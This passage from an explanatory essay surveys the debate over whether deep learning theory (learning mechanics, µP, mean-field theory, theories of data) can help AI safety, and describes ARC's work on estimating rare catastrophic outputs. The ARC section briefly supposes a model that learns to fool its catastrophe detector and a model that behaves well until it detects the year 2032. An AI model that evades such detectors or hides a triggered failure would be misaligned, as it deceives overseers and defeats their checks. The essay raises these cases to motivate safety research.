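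The other is to explain why mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues compare training to evolution, which explains anatomy that would otherwise look arbitrary. Interpretability would in turn give theorists specific phenomena to explain, as it already has with induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

They also argue that regulators will find it difficult to control a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter.

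The proposed partnership has produced few results so far that bear on safety. A convincing result would be a theory correctly predicting that an interpretability tool will fail in certain networks, and only those, because a standard assumption breaks down in them.

### A sceptical review, partly withdrawn

LessWrong writer LawrenceC reviewed the learning mechanics proposal in *Quick Paper Review* (2026), praising the paper as an overview but rejecting the confident claim in its title. LawrenceC's main safety objection is that learning mechanics aims too low. Even moderately ambitious interpretability projects try to work out the algorithms in a particular network so that someone could audit it, but learning mechanics, LawrenceC writes, offers "no hope" of this.

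LawrenceC also doubts that the theory is useful. Theorists have mostly used it to explain patterns that experimenters had already found. µP is the main exception, but one can also derive such scaling rules from experiments or a simple toy model. LawrenceC adds that, according to deep learning engineers, academic theory of this kind has not helped with large language models. This evidence is second-hand, and developers of several language models have reported using µP.

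Simon and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, and meanwhile hope for "local theories" of parts of deep learning. They do not promise audits of individual networks. Both sides therefore largely agree on what learning mechanics attempts, but disagree on how much it is worth on its own.

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* partly retracts LawrenceC's criticism from a few days earlier, after conversations with Vaintrob and other researchers prompted a second look at the literature. Tensor Programs, which LawrenceC had regarded as one brilliant person's isolated achievement, grew out of earlier work at Google Brain on how signals travel forwards and backwards through wide random networks. Preactivations in these networks are Gaussian at infinite width, so the Google Brain researchers could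 track a signal from layer to layer using a formula for the preactivations' variances and correlations. Greg Yang collaborated with members of this group, and Tensor Programs extended their approach to training.

In a partial retraction, LawrenceC now credits mean-field theory and Tensor Programs with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, and recommends them to newcomers who prefer mathematics to engineering. But LawrenceC still considers it far from established that a theory will explain why overparametrized networks generalize, why particular architectures work, or which features networks learn.

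The objection about audits also still holds. It would be much weaker if someone used the theory to find a mechanism that other methods had missed in a particular network.

### Does µP bear on safety?

A reader of the retraction found µP interesting and expected to use it for tuning, but could not see how it might lead to an understanding relevant to safety. The reader argued that it only keeps the sizes of activations stable. LawrenceC agreed that µP by itself is not relevant to safety, except that it may discourage people from using the NTK limit as a model of real networks, which few people probably did anyway. LawrenceC instead used µP as evidence against dismissing deep learning theory for having no practical successes.

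The experiments on hyperparameter transfer support this modest view, since a shared learning rate is weak evidence of shared features. µP could still matter indirectly if it made small models better at predicting the behaviour of large ones. Researchers could test this by training small and large networks under both µP and the standard parametrization, on tasks where a network can rely on either of two cues, such as the handwriting or the ten informative pixels in the altered digit images. They would then check whether small networks predict which cue the large ones use better under µP. If they did not, µP would still be useful only for tuning.

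### What to expect of an unfinished theory

In a comment on LawrenceC's 2026 post *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, Vaintrob defended theory by comparing it to early twentieth-century physics. Suppose people then had feared that the sun would destroy the earth. Physicists had experimental regularities, toy models and incomplete theories, none of which fully explained the sun. Vaintrob argued that it would have been a mistake to conclude they were on the wrong track, because a theory explains only small fractions of what people observe until enough of its parts are in place.

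LawrenceC replied that physicists before the Second World War already knew a good deal about the sun, and compared their knowledge with the state of deep learning theory:

| Known about the sun | Nearest equivalent in deep learning, 2026 |
|---|---|
| What it consists of | only very rudimentary ideas |
| How it produces energy | only very rudimentary ideas |
| How a star's mass, brightness and temperature are related | scaling laws |
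| Two kinds of remnant it might leave | perhaps infinite-width and infinite-depth limits |
| How long the changes would take | how well deep learning works in practice |

The first two rows matter most because they concern how training produces capable systems. LawrenceC nevertheless wants much more investment in theory, and complains that researchers in learning mechanics have lowered their ambitions until the work is uninteresting. In LawrenceC's view, a broad theory should earn credit by offering a clear new insight, as relativity and quantum mechanics did, or by producing striking experimental results.

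Vaintrob points out that theorists can add finite-width corrections to the NTK limit, but they are then correcting a network whose features do not change during training, and most of its poor generalization remains. Mean-field theory starts from a different solution, in which the neurons have already adapted to the task. Vaintrob compares this to expanding around a nontrivial classical theory in physics instead of a trivial one.

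According to Vaintrob, an infinitely wide mean-field network with Bayesian learning needs only a polynomial number of examples to learn any function that a small circuit can compute. For an input with 100 coordinates, a polynomial number might be 100², or 10,000, while an exponential number such as 2^100 is about 10^30. The work was unpublished at the time of the exchange. In *generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob later presented the paper, written with Kaarel Hänni, as resolving, up to some important details, when such networks can learn a function from polynomially many examples.

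The result has two limits that matter for alignment. It covers only the number of examples needed, and Bayesian learning can also require enormous computation, as it did in the guarantees for multi-index targets. Vaintrob also says that the network may not learn the same mechanism as the small circuit, so the two could behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. It would impress both sides if the theory correctly predicted which of several equally accurate small circuits trained networks use for a task.

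### Does the theory ignore the data?

Any theory of what networks learn has to account for the data. LawrenceC traces the clearest demonstration of this to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, a 2016 paper by Zhang, Hardt, Recht and others, who trained standard networks as usual on images with random labels. According to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, the networks fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly without many additional steps, and an ImageNet network reached 95.2% accuracy on its randomly labelled training set. The same networks, trained the same way, generalize when the labels are real, so a measure of simplicity that depends only on the type of network and the training method cannot explain the difference.

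Some critics in alignment discussions argue that if results about wide networks are the same for sensible data and random data, they cannot explain anything that arises only from sensible data, including intelligent behaviour. Defenders reply that this objection applies to much of the work on the NTK limit but not to mean-field theory, whose equations include the data.

Critics also argue that the theory adds no understanding of the data distribution, even if that distribution appears in its equations. The theory turns a complicated distribution of data into a complicated distribution of neurons. The simple laws that people use, such as those for initial weights and learning rates, barely involve the data.

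The solved cases count against the first argument, because the kernels in Bordelon and Pehlevan's linear example and the training times in the staircase theorems both depend on the target. The data matter even in the NTK limit, where, as Simon and colleagues note, theorists can predict a linearized network's error from the structure of the inputs and the target.

The second argument is harder to answer. µP prescribes the same scaling for photographs whether their labels are real or random. The equations that do include the data generally need every example, and solving them doesn't show which property of the dataset produced the learned features. This would change if a short statistical summary of a dataset predicted those features as well as the full dataset does. One could test such a summary by generating artificial data that match it and checking whether networks learn the same features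 from the artificial data as from the original.

### Is a theory of data the missing piece?

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that since the theory of learning has become sophisticated and still explains little about the largest language models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. The commenter compared this with neuroscience, where knowing how single neurons work helps researchers see how much of the brain's complexity must lie in its larger organization.

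The commenter also explained that a theory of data is difficult because nobody has a principled way to calculate in advance how similar two tasks are, given only a function that scores answers for each. This is true even though people can see that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than designing a jet turbine.

LawrenceC was not persuaded, arguing that sophisticated mathematics is not evidence that theorists have exhausted the learning process as an explanation, because learning theory was already sophisticated in 2016 and turned out to be even less relevant. Much simpler work has arguably achieved more. Toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses in production. LawrenceC also pointed out that data cannot be the whole explanation, since a rock learns nothing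 from any amount of data.

Simon and colleagues want both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. They suspect that networks often learn from a small set of statistics, but do not know which ones, or whether they are the same for different models and stages of training. Some candidates appear in many datasets. For example, word frequencies in many languages follow a power law called Zipf's law, and researchers often model both images and text as hierarchies of parts.

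The post *thoughts on learning mechanics* is by a researcher in this area who likes the programme but has yet to find a satisfying theory of data. The researcher thinks work on single-index models comes closest, because it expresses the idea that only a few directions in the data matter. But in that work the theorist chooses the direction, and it does not show that natural language has only a few relevant ones.

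Principles of Intelligence has organized its research around this gap. Greenspan describes three teams working on learning theory (led by Vaintrob), interpretability tools, and models of data. The third team builds artificial datasets with a known structure, so that the others can check whether the theory predicts what a network learns and whether the tools recover it. This is a sensible way to test the tools, but success on artificial data would not show that natural data have the same kind of structure.

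Experiments could at least separate the effect of the data from the effects of architecture, optimizer and width. If changing the data replaces a model's features while changing the other three leaves them nearly the same, a theory of data deserves priority. Evidence that different models learn similar representations partly supports this, but it depends on the measure of similarity and does not cover behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

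### Wide random networks and rare catastrophes

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) study wide networks with a different goal, estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic. This does not require naming the model's features.

ARC's post *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan. Developers build a detector C that scores how catastrophic an output is, and train the model M to keep the average score C(M(x)) low over inputs x from some distribution. The post identifies two problems with this plan. A model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. Even with a perfect detector, the average is hard to compute, because random testing is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. If one input in a billion causes a catastrophe, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of including one.

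Rare failures matter because they can become common when conditions change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before that date might never reveal the problem. Hilton therefore considers examining the network's internals more promising than only observing its outputs.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports progress on the much simpler problem of estimating the average output, over Gaussian inputs, of a multilayer perceptron with random weights. Sampling estimates this by running the network on many inputs and averaging the outputs. ARC's method calculates the estimate from the weights without running the network. For wide networks, it was more accurate than sampling both in theory and in practice.

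Such a calculation is simple for a network with one hidden layer. If the input coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, a neuron with weight vector w receives an input w·x that is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the length of w. The average of ReLU(w·x) is then the length of w divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 times the length of w. Multiplying each neuron's average by its output weight and adding the results gives the network's exact average output. In deeper layers, each neuron adds up many activations, so its input is still close to Gaussian in a wide random network, and the calculation can continue approximately from layer to layer.

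ARC calls the result an early step. The networks are untrained, so the result does not cover learned features, and training can destroy the simple statistics, as it did in Vyas and colleagues' image networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites others to submit algorithms that estimate a random network's average output from its weights, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

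Wide random networks are also useful for studying ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture, which is, roughly, that a surprising regularity in a network always has an explanation that a computer can check efficiently. Testing this requires a standard for what counts as surprising. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Dunbar and a co-author propose wide random networks whose activation functions average to zero as this standard, because their outputs on different inputs are nearly independent.

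For alignment, the decisive test of ARC's approach is whether its estimates still outperform sampling on a trained network in which researchers have planted a rare failure.
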